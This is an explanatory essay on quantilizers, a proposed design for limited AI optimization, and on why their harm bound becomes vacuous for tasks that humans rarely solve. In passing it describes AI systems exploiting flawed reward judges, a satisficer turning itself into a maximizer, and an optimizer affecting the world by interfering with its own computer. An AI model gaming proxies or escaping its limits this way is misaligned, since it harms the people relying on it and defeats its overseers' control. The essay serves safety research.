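# Why quantilizers lose their safety bound on tasks whose solutions are rare under human behavior

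## What a quantilizer is and what its bound promises

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an artificial agent that optimizes only up to a point. A maximizer, the standard model of an ideal agent, takes the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, usually those a person might take in the same situation, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of that distribution. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the idea in online posts in 2015 and in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper for AAAI's 2016 workshop on *AI, Ethics, and Society*.

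If the score fails to count some harm, a quantilizer causes on average at most 1/q times as much of that harm as the trusted distribution would. For example, a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of what people do can raise expected harm at most tenfold. But if people almost never solve a task, a quantilizer can solve it reliably only by sampling from a tiny fraction of what people do, which makes 1/q so large that the bound no longer rules anything out.

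### A score that leaves things out

Designers can rarely write down everything they care about. The utility function or reward they do write down is a *proxy score*, and any harm it doesn't count is a *hidden cost*. *New paper*, MIRI's November 2015 announcement of Taylor's workshop paper, gives the example of a maximizer that tries to win money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

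An imperfect score may rank typical actions quite well and go wrong only on a few strange ones. But a maximizer picks the action with the highest score, so an action is more likely to be picked if its score is too high. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a text generator that produces three outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, while a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly but gives the highest score to the rare one, which is the worst of the three. Someone who drew ten outputs to check the reward would miss the rare one about four times in five.

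This problem already arises in language model training, where developers often train a model against a judge, an automated stand-in for human opinion. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes how a judge's scores can match the true reward on typical outputs but be too high on a few rare ones, so a sample of typical outputs doesn't reveal the error. Developers usually guard against this by collecting new human comparisons as the model changes and retraining the reward model on them, which is slow and expensive.

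An older remedy is to have the agent *satisfice*, which means settling for any option that clears a threshold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested this for AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). It isn't enough, because a threshold sets a minimum score without limiting how strange the plan may be. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a clever system directed to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as is physically possible, which would easily clear the threshold. Bostrom acknowledged this flaw. *Mild optimization*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, adds that a satisficer able to modify itself may turn itself into a maximizer, since that would probably clear the threshold too.

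### How a quantilizer chooses

Taylor's design limits the strangeness directly. It needs a *base distribution*, written γ, which assigns each action a the probability γ(a) that, say, a person would take it. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. Rank all the actions by proxy score, best first.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up base probabilities, until the total reaches q. Discard everything below that point. If the last action would overshoot, keep only as much of its probability as fits.
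3. Divide each kept probability by q, so that together they sum to 1.
4. Draw one action at random with these new probabilities.

Within the kept fraction, an action that people often take is still more likely to be chosen than one they rarely take, even if the rare one scores higher. At q = 1, the agent discards nothing and imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the actions the base distribution can produce.

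The three-output example illustrates the second step. At q = 0.5, the agent keeps the rare bad output's full probability of 0.02 and 0.48 of the best output's 0.49. Dividing by 0.5 gives the bad output a probability of 0.04 and the best output 0.96. Expected acceptability is 0.88, compared with 0.74 for plain imitation and 0.4 for the maximizer.

For a larger example, suppose a client asks a program to choose one plan for investing $1 million over a year, and the base distribution is what human fund managers would do with the money. The proxy score is expected profit and the hidden cost is expected damage to other people, both in thousands of dollars. The numbers are illustrative. The program has no access to the hidden-cost column.

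| Plan | Base probability | Proxy score | Hidden cost | Probability at q = 0.5 | Probability at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a market crash, then cause one | 0.1% | 900 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Spread false rumors about a firm and bet against it | 0.9% | 300 | 500 | 1.8% | 9% |
| Trade on an insider's tip | 3% | 200 | 20 | 6% | 30% |
| Borrow heavily to buy a few shares | 6% | 150 | 10 | 12% | 60% |
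| Buy small technology firms | 15% | 100 | 4 | 30% | 0 |
| Buy a broad index fund | 25% | 90 | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| Mix shares and bonds | 20% | 60 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy corporate bonds | 15% | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy gold | 10% | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Back a friend's failing factory | 5% | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 1 the program behaves like a randomly chosen fund manager. Its expected score is 76.1 and its expected hidden cost is 20. Half of that cost comes from the crash plan, although only one manager in a thousand would choose it. The averages for the other settings follow from the same columns:

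| Agent | Expected score | Expected hidden cost | Bound on hidden cost (20/q) | Score minus hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 (imitation) | 76.1 | 20 | 20 | 56.1 |
| q = 0.5 | 112.2 | 33.6 | 40 | 78.6 |
| q = 0.1 | 186 | 157 | 200 | 29 |
| Maximizer (q = 0.001 or less) | 900 | 10,000 | 20,000 at q = 0.001 | −9,100 |

A little selection helps here, because sampling from only the top half of the distribution raises the profit by more than it raises the damage. By q = 0.1, the program's score has more than doubled, but it does worse than plain imitation once the damage is counted. The maximizer always chooses the crash plan.

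### Why the bound holds

The proof takes two steps, and the first concerns probabilities alone. Write P(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Above the cut-off, P(a) is exactly γ(a)/q. Below it, P(a) is zero. The action at the cut-off gets whatever probability remains, and Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, spells out why this remainder is never too large: the base probabilities of that action and everything above it add up to at least q, so the remainder can't exceed the action's full share, γ(a)/q. For every action, therefore,

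P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

The *density ratio* P(a)/γ(a) is how many times more likely action a is under the agent than under the base distribution. A quantilizer keeps this ratio at or below 1/q for every action.

Now let c(a) be any hidden cost that is never negative. Multiply both sides of the inequality by c(a) and add up over all actions:

Σ P(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the right side is the base distribution's expected hidden cost multiplied by 1/q, the *cost multiplier*. In MIRI's two standard cases, an agent that keeps the top 10% of actions has an expected cost at most 10 times the base distribution's, and for one that keeps the top 1%, it is at most 100 times.

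The only assumption the proof makes about c is that it is never negative, since hidden benefits would break the second step. The designer does not need to list the possible harms or know which actions carry them. If c is 1 for actions that cause a catastrophe and 0 for all others, the expected cost is the probability of catastrophe. So if one draw from the base distribution causes a catastrophe with probability h, the quantilizer does so with probability at most h/q. For example, if h is one in a million and q is 1%, that probability is at most one in ten thousand.

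The same cap limits the probability that a quantilizer will get around its limits by building a maximizer. If only one person in a billion would respond to the task that way, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so with probability at most one in a hundred million, however well the plan scores. As MIRI puts it, maximizing may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize.

Taylor had arrived at the inequality earlier in 2015 through an example about burritos. *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, a post by Taylor, describes a system that learns the distribution of ordinary burritos, atom by atom, and prints new ones in a nanofactory. The factory can't print every configuration. If the system sampled from the ordinary distribution restricted to printable burritos, and the only printable ones happened to contain hostile nanomachines, it would be certain to print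 a hostile burrito. Taylor measured the danger in "bits of unnaturalness", the logarithm of the largest density ratio. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 uses up to about 3.3 bits, and one with q = 0.01 up to about 6.6. Restricting the output to a one-in-a-million set uses about 20.

Taylor thought a one-in-a-million burrito was unlikely to be dangerous, which seems fair for burritos. But 20 bits means a multiplier of about a million, so the bound is reassuring only if dangerous burritos are much rarer than one in a million to begin with. The post also warns that a tight limit on unnaturalness could paralyze a system, because any new way of making burritos yields ones that older methods were unlikely to produce, even though most are harmless. Taylor saw no clear way to tell the safe unusual burritos from the unsafe ones.

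### Why no other policy with this guarantee scores higher

No agent with the same guarantee can achieve higher expected utility than a quantilizer. Taylor proved this in "Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint", a post that LessWrong's *Quantilization* index dates to 28 September 2015. The constraint requires that, for *every* non-negative cost function, the agent's expected cost be at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

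The proof first reverses the earlier argument to show that every policy satisfying the constraint must obey the cap P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q on each action separately. Suppose a policy P makes some action a* more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution γ does. Let the cost function assign 1/γ(a*) to a* and zero to every other action. The base distribution's expected cost is then exactly 1, while the policy's is P(a*)/γ(a*), which is more than 1/q, so the policy violates the constraint. (If the base distribution never takes a*, any positive cost on a* gives the same result, because the base distribution's expected cost is zero and the policy's is positive.)

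The agent must now distribute a total probability of 1 across actions, without exceeding any action's cap, to get the highest expected score. It does this by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probability runs out. Under any other allocation, moving some probability from a worse action to a better one still below its cap would raise the expected score. The filled caps add up to 1 exactly when the base probabilities of those actions add up to q, so this allocation is the quantilizer.

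In the investment example, suppose an agent nearly always copies the fund managers but takes the top-scoring plan about 0.9% of the time. In total, it chooses the crash plan 1% of the time, ten times as often as the managers do. Its cost multiplier is therefore 10, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1, but its expected score is only about 84, compared with 186 for the quantilizer.

Other natural-looking compromises do much worse. For example, an agent could maximize a weighted sum of the proxy score and some measure of resemblance to human behavior, but Carey points out that it would still settle on a single action. Where actions vary continuously, as with the forces on a robot's joints, each individual action has base probability zero, so the worst-case hidden cost has no limit. The quantilizer gets its guarantee from choosing at random.

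The constraint covers every cost function with a low average under the base distribution, because the theorem assumes the designer knows nothing else about the hidden costs. Under that assumption, no method that meets the constraint does better than a quantilizer. A designer who could rule out some of these cost functions in advance would have a weaker constraint to satisfy and might do better.

### The agent against an adversary

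Taylor gave a second derivation in "Another view of quantilizers: avoiding Goodhart's Law" (dated 9 January 2016 on LessWrong). Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimize for it. The proxy score is an estimate of an action's true value, and the designer knows that the estimate is off by at most k on average across the base distribution. An imaginary adversary who knows the agent's policy then chooses the true values to hurt the agent as much as possible within that limit. Raising a true value above its score would only help the agent, so the adversary uses the whole error allowance to lower true values, which amounts to assigning hidden costs to actions.

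An adversary does the most damage by placing the cost where the density ratio is highest. Against a maximizer, that is the one action it takes. In the investment example with k = 20, the adversary can assign a cost of 20,000 to the crash plan, because the fund managers choose that plan only once in a thousand times. Against a quantilizer, every action it fully keeps has the same density ratio, 1/q, so the expected cost is k/q no matter which of those actions the adversary chooses.

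So the agent is guaranteed at least its expected score minus k/q. Doing nothing is worth zero, so the best strategy is to find the q with the highest guarantee and act only if that guarantee is positive. For k = 20, the guarantee is 56.1 at q = 1, 72.2 at q = 0.5, which is the highest available, and −14 at q = 0.1. The agent actually gained 29 at q = 0.1, because some of the managers' hidden cost belonged to low-scoring plans that the quantilizer discards, but it can't know this in advance. If k were larger than 76.1, the managers' own expected profit, no q would give a positive guarantee, and the agent would do nothing.

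This is a pessimistic way to plan, since real hidden costs have no opponent behind them. But it is more reasonable than it sounds, because a search for high scores quite reliably finds overrated actions even when nobody intends harm, as happened with the language model judges.

### What the bound needs

The bound is relative to the base distribution's expected cost, so a tenfold increase is usually tolerable if that cost is small but may not be if it is large. Safety therefore depends on choosing a base distribution with a low expected cost. Human behavior seems like a sensible candidate because most of what people do is fairly harmless. Even so, MIRI warned in 2015 that the method "depends strongly" on how the designer specifies the distribution and behaves poorly when ordinary actions tend to have extremely good or bad expected outcomes.

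The bound also applies only to a single draw, so the "action" has to include all the behavior the bound is meant to cover. In the investment example, it is a plan for the full year. If an agent quantilizes many small decisions in sequence, the multiplier can compound with each one.

LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a reply in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, calls training one an open problem.

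Even with a working quantilizer, someone would have to choose the base distribution, which Taylor and colleagues identified in 2016 as the main problem. The distribution has to be safe to sample from, and a random action from its top 1% has to be likely to solve the task. Either requirement is manageable alone. Ordinary human behavior is reasonably safe, but on a hard enough problem even the best 1% of what people would do mostly fails. A distribution rich in solutions would have to come from a more capable source, and everyday experience could no longer show that it is safe. A similar worry about the long run appears on LessWrong, where the concern is that if good outcomes are very improbable given the status quo, a quantilizer would probably aim for something short of them.

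## A research problem that one human attempt in a million would solve

Suppose a foundation asks a quantilizer to cure a cancer that decades of research have failed to cure. The base distribution is the distribution of attempts that would result if the foundation picked a trained researcher at random and paid for five years in a laboratory. The *solution rate*, p, is the probability that one draw from this distribution solves the task, which here is one in a million. The proxy score is 1 for an attempt that ends in a cure and 0 for any other. The quantilizer predicts these scores correctly, draws one attempt from the top fraction q and carries it out. The numbers are illustrative, and the derivations below are original to this text unless cited.

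### The price of a likely cure

When q is greater than p, the quantilizer keeps every attempt that finds a cure, plus some that don't. The attempts that find a cure have a total base probability of p, and dividing by q raises this to p/q. When q is at most p, the quantilizer keeps only attempts that find a cure. It therefore succeeds with probability min(1, p/q).

| Fraction q | Chance of a cure | Cost multiplier 1/q |
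|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2 in a million | 50% | 500,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100% | 1,000,000 |

A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of attempts still fails 9,999 times in 10,000. An even chance of a cure needs q = 2 in a million, and the expected hidden harm can then be 500,000 times what a random researcher would cause. On an easy task that people complete half the time, q = 0.5 makes success certain, and the multiplier is only 2.

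The formula is a best case, because it assumes that the plan determines success. If success were instead a matter of luck, with every plan having the same one-in-a-million chance, all plans would have the same expected score. Selecting among them would then gain nothing, and the quantilizer would succeed once in a million attempts at any q. In real research, success presumably depends partly on the plan and partly on luck.

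The score may also fail to distinguish real cures from fake ones. Suppose one researcher in 100,000 would falsify the trial data well enough to earn a score of 1. There are then ten fake cures for every real one, and a quantilizer that breaks ties at random finds a real cure at most one time in eleven. Lowering q further doesn't help, because real and fake cures earn the same score.

### Why no other policy pays less

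A cleverer design could not avoid such a large multiplier and still have the same chance of finding the cure. Suppose that any policy finds a cure with probability s, and that every attempt that finds a cure has a hidden cost of 1 and every other attempt has a hidden cost of 0. The expected hidden cost is p under the base distribution and s under the policy, so the policy multiplies it by s/p, which is again 500,000 for an even chance of a cure.

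If people find a cure with probability p and a policy finds one with probability s, the policy's density ratio must be at least s/p on some cure. A quantilizer with q = p/s has a multiplier of exactly s/p, so no policy with the same success rate can have a lower one, which agrees with Taylor's optimality theorem.

This cost function treats curing cancer as the harm, which nobody at the foundation believes. If they could rule it out, the lower bound would no longer apply, but to do that they would need to know something about what successful attempts are like. Only one attempt in a million succeeds, and they can infer very little about it from knowing that researchers are mostly harmless.

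### When the bound becomes vacuous

The worst-case risk of catastrophe depends on how p compares with h, the *catastrophe rate* of the base distribution. The table gives this worst case, h/q, for several values of h, first with q low enough to make a cure certain and then with q set for an even chance of one.

| Catastrophe rate h | Worst case at q = 1 in a million | Worst case at q = 2 in a million |
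|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 in a million | 1 (vacuous) | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 (vacuous) | 1 (vacuous) |

When q = p, the bound on the probability of catastrophe is h/p, the rate of catastrophes in human attempts divided by the rate of solutions. A catastrophe rate of one in a million is very low by everyday standards, but cures are just as rare here, so the bound is 1. That bound is *vacuous* because no probability exceeds 1. If solutions were ten times rarer, catastrophes would also have to be ten times rarer to keep the same bound.

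Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues found a similar limit in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their agent moves among states that each display a reward, which is false in the corrupt states. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose displayed reward reaches a threshold, and stays there. Their bound on how much reward the agent loses becomes vacuous once there are as many corrupt states as states that reach the threshold, since all of the latter could then be corrupt.

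That agent can lower its threshold, accepting slightly worse rewards to choose from a larger set in which corrupt states are a smaller share. The best threshold in the paper is 1 minus the square root of the corrupt fraction, which is 0.99 when one state in 10,000 is corrupt and 0.9 when one in 100 is. A quantilizer could make the same trade by raising q on a problem with partial credit. In the cancer project, a cure scores 1 and everything else scores 0, so a larger q only adds failures.

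### The bound and the actual risk

A vacuous bound means only that the base distribution's average can't rule out a catastrophe. The actual risk depends on which attempts are catastrophic.

Suppose the chance that a human attempt finds a cure (p) and the chance that it causes a catastrophe (h) are both one in a million. Out of a billion attempts, about 1,000 find a cure and about 1,000 cause a catastrophe. At q = p, the quantilizer picks one of the cures at random, so its risk is the share of cures that also cause a catastrophe.

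| Where the 1,000 catastrophes fall | Catastrophic cures | Quantilizer's risk at q = p |
|---|---|---|
| All among the failures | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated to the score | 0.001 on average | 1 in a million |
| 1% among the cures | 10 | 1% |
| Half among the cures | 500 | 50% |
| All among the cures | 1,000 | 100% |

Human attempts cause catastrophes at the same rate, h, in every row. If the catastrophes come from laboratory accidents that are equally likely in failed and successful projects, selecting for success leaves the risk at h. If they come from incompetence, selection makes the quantilizer safer than the researchers. The risk reaches h/p only if every attempt that causes a catastrophe also finds a cure, which might happen if the only approach that works is an engineered virus that destroys tumors and then spreads out of control.

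It's hard to say in general which row a real problem belongs in. Most known ways of causing a catastrophe do nothing to cure cancer, which is a reason for optimism. But a problem that only one attempt in a million solves has usually resisted ordinary methods, so the successful attempts are likely to be unusual in other ways too. They may use more resources or take risks that other researchers would refuse. And if it's easier to get a high score by cheating than by solving the problem, the top-ranked attempts will include the ones that cheat.

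MIRI uses cancer as an example of how the base distribution can protect against a badly specified goal. If a system's goal is to reduce cancer rates, and giving people some other terminal illness would be a bizarre way to do so under the base distribution, a quantilizer is less likely to choose that plan. This works well while q is large. But a quantilizer doesn't change the relative odds of the attempts above the cut-off, and on this problem a real cure is also rare. If one researcher in a million would find a real cure and one in a billion would choose the harmful plan, the quantilizer chooses the harmful plan about once in a thousand times at q = p. If the two are equally rare, it does so half the time, so the protection depends on the harmful plan being much rarer than the cure.

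### When the attempt is worth making

The guarantee from Taylor's adversarial derivation, expected score minus k/q, also shows when the foundation should run the quantilizer at all. Let a cure be worth B, let a failure be worth nothing, and let k be the expected hidden cost of one human attempt. For any q of p or more, the expected score is Bp/q, so the guarantee is

Bp/q − k/q = (Bp − k)/q.

The guarantee is positive exactly when Bp is greater than k. Plain imitation (q = 1) guarantees Bp − k, so the same condition applies to it. Lowering q from 1 to p enlarges the guaranteed gain or loss without changing its sign. Below q = p, the chance of a cure can't rise any further but k/q keeps growing, so q = p is the best setting if Bp is greater than k. Otherwise, it is best to do nothing.

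Suppose a cure is worth $1 billion, which makes Bp equal to $1,000. The table compares two possible hidden costs.

| Fraction q | Guarantee if k = $100 | Guarantee if k = $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900 | −$1,000 |
| 0.01 | $90,000 | −$100,000 |
| 2 in a million | $450 million | −$500 million |
| 1 in a million | $900 million | −$1 billion |
| 1 in 2 million | $800 million | −$3 billion |

The allowance of $1,000 of unintended harm per researcher over five years has to cover catastrophes. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a rate of one in ten billion uses up the whole allowance. More generally, h/p has to be smaller than the value of success divided by the cost of a catastrophe.

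The rule changes slightly when attempts are expensive. If each one costs $1 million in wages and equipment, and the score includes that cost, imitation loses nearly $1 million per attempt. The quantilizer at q = p, with k = $100, still guarantees about $899 million, because it pays for one attempt instead of a million. So selection can make a wasteful research program profitable, but not if the program's hidden costs exceed $1,000 per attempt.

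Hidden benefits also weaken the guarantee. A failed project may train students or produce a useful by-product that the score ignores. The foundation sees only the net hidden cost, after these benefits have offset some of the harm, and the quantilizer may discard the benefits along with the failures. Carey extends Taylor's guarantee to this case. If the hidden benefit of an attempt can reach c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. With k = $100 and c = $500, the guarantee at q = 2 in a million drops from $450 million to about $200 million. If c is above about $900, no guarantee is left.

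A ceiling on the possible damage would help much more. If no attempt could cause more than $300 million of hidden harm, taking the best one would guarantee at least $700 million, whatever k was. Carey proves that when hidden harm has a ceiling and hidden benefits have none, the best guarantee comes from either full optimization or plain imitation, never from a q in between. Catastrophes are a problem because nobody can put a ceiling that low on their damage.

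Taylor's paper also proposes a variant, "targeted-impact" quantilization, that might allow larger benefits without a proportional increase in possible harm. According to MIRI, the designer would specify a restricted domain in which the quantilizer must have low impact, without requiring low impact overall. The foundation might, for instance, require low impact on governments and power grids while allowing a large impact on cancer. That would exclude the cost function behind the s/p lower bound, which counts the cure itself as a possible harm. The difficulty is defining the restricted domain so that it includes every serious harm.

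### How many trials would establish that h is low enough

So far we have assumed that the foundation knows h. In practice it would have to estimate h, probably from a record with no catastrophes. Surgeons face the same problem when they estimate the risk of death from an operation that has never killed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained that if a complication hasn't occurred in n cases, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. This is because n independent attempts all avoid a catastrophe with probability (1 − h)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−hn), which falls to 5% when hn is about 3.

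To limit the worst case at q = p to 1%, the foundation has to show that h is below 1% of p, or one in 100 million. That takes about 300 million attempts without a catastrophe. If a million researchers each finished one attempt a year, the test would take 300 years.

| Worst case to establish at q = p | Required limit on h | Clean attempts needed | Cures expected along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (vacuous) | 1 in a million | 3 million | 3 |
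| 10% | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3,000 |

The main difficulty is the expected number of cures in the last column, which is 3 divided by the worst-case risk the foundation wants to establish and doesn't depend on p. However hard the research problem is, humans would be expected to solve it many times before a test was long enough to justify the quantilizer. The foundation also wouldn't need the failed attempts. If it had 300 cures and none was catastrophic, the same rule would directly limit the catastrophic share of cures to 1%, and at q = p that share is the quantilizer's risk.

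The foundation could reduce the number of new trials it needs by pooling evidence from other problems. Researchers have already attempted a great many, and if catastrophes are about equally likely whatever the topic, those attempts count toward the 300 million. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, examine how to include prior knowledge when nobody has yet observed the event. In the simplest version, prior confidence is treated as m imaginary clean trials, and the limit becomes roughly 3/(n + m). To replace the test altogether, the foundation's confidence would have to be equivalent to 300 million clean trials. That much confidence isn't absurd for something like ordinary office work, but it's much harder to defend for whatever the most successful cancer researcher in a million does.

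The same arithmetic applies when AI developers test language models for rare harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a test that finds no harm should shift the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. If the given rate is one in 100, 458 trials without harm shift the odds tenfold. The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the rate, so a rate of one in 100 million requires about 460 million. With 100,000 trials, finding no harm can't shift the odds even twofold if the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The foundation needs to rule out a rate more than a thousand times lower than that.

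The n in these formulas has to count independent draws, and published test results often don't give that number. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reviews reports of zero or near-zero rates from AI developers. One result came from repeated runs of a single task. Another counted a challenge as solved if any of its attempts succeeded, with 5 to 30 attempts depending on the challenge. Neither count can be used directly as n. If a report gives a rate of 0% without the number of trials or a rounding rule, readers can't even tell whether the event never happened.

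Small tests can miss rare harmful outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model with safety training. The model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, they found at least one harmful answer for 74% of them.

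Angell and colleagues also reduce the burden with importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for the difference. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

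A twentyfold reduction would cut 300 million attempts to 15 million. The reduction may be larger for rarer events, but Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only because drawing 10,000 samples per request was feasible, and nobody can check an estimate of one in 100 million that way. The method also needs the probability of each answer under both distributions, which a language model provides but a human researcher doesn't.

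Extrapolation would require even fewer attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the estimated risk of each query in a small test set to forecast the worst risks in deployments up to a thousand times larger, and suggests that the method would work at even larger scales. A thousandfold reduction would bring the foundation's test to 300,000 attempts, which is at least imaginable. But the forecast assumes that extreme cases continue a pattern already visible in milder ones. That is plausible for rude or dishonest answers, which vary in severity, but a new kind of catastrophe may have no milder cases to extrapolate from.

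Kaur's more hopeful result is that a well-designed search for trouble can replace a huge number of passive trials. If a procedure would expose a dangerous system 90% of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 10% of the time, a single clean result provides as much evidence as about 4,400 passive trials for a harm rate of one in 1,000, or about 440 million for a rate of one in 100 million. For the foundation, this would mean having experts examine the quantilizer's chosen plan before anyone carries it out. That is a sensible precaution, but safety would then depend on the experts' ability to recognize a dangerous cure, and the quantilizer's bound would contribute little.

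### Solutions that nobody would produce

If no researcher would ever find the cure, p is zero. A quantilizer then fails to find it at every q, because it can only choose actions that the base distribution can produce. For any policy that does find the cure, the worst-case hidden harm has no limit, because actions that people never take add nothing to the average harm of human behavior, so a limit on that average doesn't constrain them.

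In theory, few solutions may have a probability of exactly zero, since someone hitting keys at random could type out the recipe for a cure. But with 100 keys and a recipe 1,000 characters long, the probability of typing one particular recipe is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, and a safety bound with a multiplier of 10²⁰⁰⁰ is no more useful than one with an infinite multiplier.

In practice, p is often zero because designers have to learn the base distribution from examples. A record of 10,000 human attempts has about a 1% chance of including a solution to a one-in-a-million problem. If the quantilizer can only choose from the recorded attempts, p is almost certainly zero. If a model generalizes from the examples, p is the probability the model assigns to a solution, and the guarantee is relative to the model's behavior instead of people's.

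The opposite problem arises if the model is too accurate. A near-perfect predictor of one particular researcher would put almost all the probability on a single course of action, leaving a quantilizer almost nothing to select from. The one-in-a-million figure makes sense only for a varied population, or for a predictor that lacks much of the information that determines the outcome.

### The argument from a 19-bit output

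One argument against quantilizers is that they are effectively ordinary optimizers, because a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. For an even chance of a cure, the limit is about 19 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text. Researchers had already considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its outputs and found the idea unsatisfactory, so by this argument quantilizers should be unsatisfactory too.

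The two perform alike because each agent can match the other if it gets a few extra bits. Suppose a random number generator draws a long list of attempts from the base distribution, and the optimizer outputs the position of the best attempt it can name. With 19 bits it can name any of the first 524,288 entries, and those include a cure with probability 41%, compared with 50% for the quantilizer. With 22 bits the probability is over 98%. Conversely, if every 19-bit string is equally likely under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻¹⁹ always picks the best string.

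The safety bounds nearly match as well. Before the generator draws the list, the probability that the optimizer will end up choosing a particular attempt is at most the number of entries times that attempt's base probability. This makes the cost multiplier at most 524,288. Once the list is fixed, however, the optimizer always picks the same entry. An adversary who had seen the list could put all the hidden cost there, so the optimizer's guarantee holds only on average over possible lists. (Actually drawing and evaluating half a million attempts has a cost of its own.)

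The equivalence is roughly correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. How much harm 19 bits can do depends on what they select from. Choosing one of half a million things that cancer researchers might do is very different from sending 19 bits to a machine that uses them as launch codes. The equivalence also applies only to the system's output, not to the process that produces it. A powerful optimizer searching for the best 19-bit message might find a way to affect the world other than through the message, such as interfering with the computer it runs on. A system that samples from a model of human behavior may be less likely to do this, but its designers would have to establish that separately.

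The equivalence is more useful for measuring the tradeoff in bits, the unit Taylor used in the burrito example. Singling out a cure takes log₂(1/p) bits, or about 20. If h is one in a billion, singling out a catastrophe takes about 30. A 20-bit output limit is then 10 bits too short to single out a catastrophe reliably, and the worst-case probability is about 2⁻¹⁰, or one in a thousand, as before. If h is also one in a million, both take about 20 bits, and no limit on the output can permit the cure while ruling out the catastrophe.

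## A trading program that decides every minute

The foundation's quantilizer made a single draw, which covered five years of research. Most software agents act, see what happens and act again. A designer can still treat a whole run as one action, but the quantilizer then needs a base distribution over complete plans, including a response to every surprise. An agent that quantilizes each decision as it comes up is much easier to build, but its safety bound is weaker. MIRI noted in 2015 that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and Taylor's post on optimality gives a small example that shows why.

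### Two games, separately or together

In each of two unrelated games, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and wins that amount. The base distribution picks both numbers uniformly at random, and q is one eighth. An agent that quantilizes each game separately names a number above 0.875 both times. An agent that quantilizes the pair draws from the eighth of pairs with the highest total winnings, which are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. It might name 0.6 and 0.95, which the first agent would never do.

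Suppose all the hidden cost falls on pairs in which both numbers exceed 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair one time in 64. The agent that plays the games separately produces one every time, so it multiplies the expected cost by 64. The agent that quantilizes the pair produces one only one time in eight, so it multiplies the expected cost by 8, which is the maximum under the bound.

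Playing separately wins more, 1.875 on average compared with 1.667, but the extra winnings come from optimizing harder. The other agent averages 1.882 if it lowers its q to one in 64, so that both have a multiplier of 64.

### How the multiplier grows

When an agent quantilizes each of T decisions at q, the density ratio of the whole sequence is the product of the ratios at each step, so the cost multiplier can reach (1/q)ᵀ.

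| Fraction q kept at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 23,000 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 38,000 | 6 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰¹ |
| 0.1 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

US stock exchanges are open for 390 minutes a day. To keep the multiplier for the day to at most 10, a program that decides every minute needs q = 0.994, so it can discard only the worst 0.6% of its options each time. To keep to the same multiplier for a year, it can discard only about one part in 43,000 each time, so it barely optimizes.

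Quantilizing whole plans doesn't help if the task needs many correct decisions. Suppose a task takes 20 decisions and people get each one right half the time, whatever happened before. They then solve the whole task in 1 of 2²⁰ attempts, or about one in a million. A quantilizer over whole plans needs q that low to solve the task reliably, which gives it a multiplier of about a million. An agent that quantilizes each decision at q = 0.5 also solves the task reliably and has the same multiplier.

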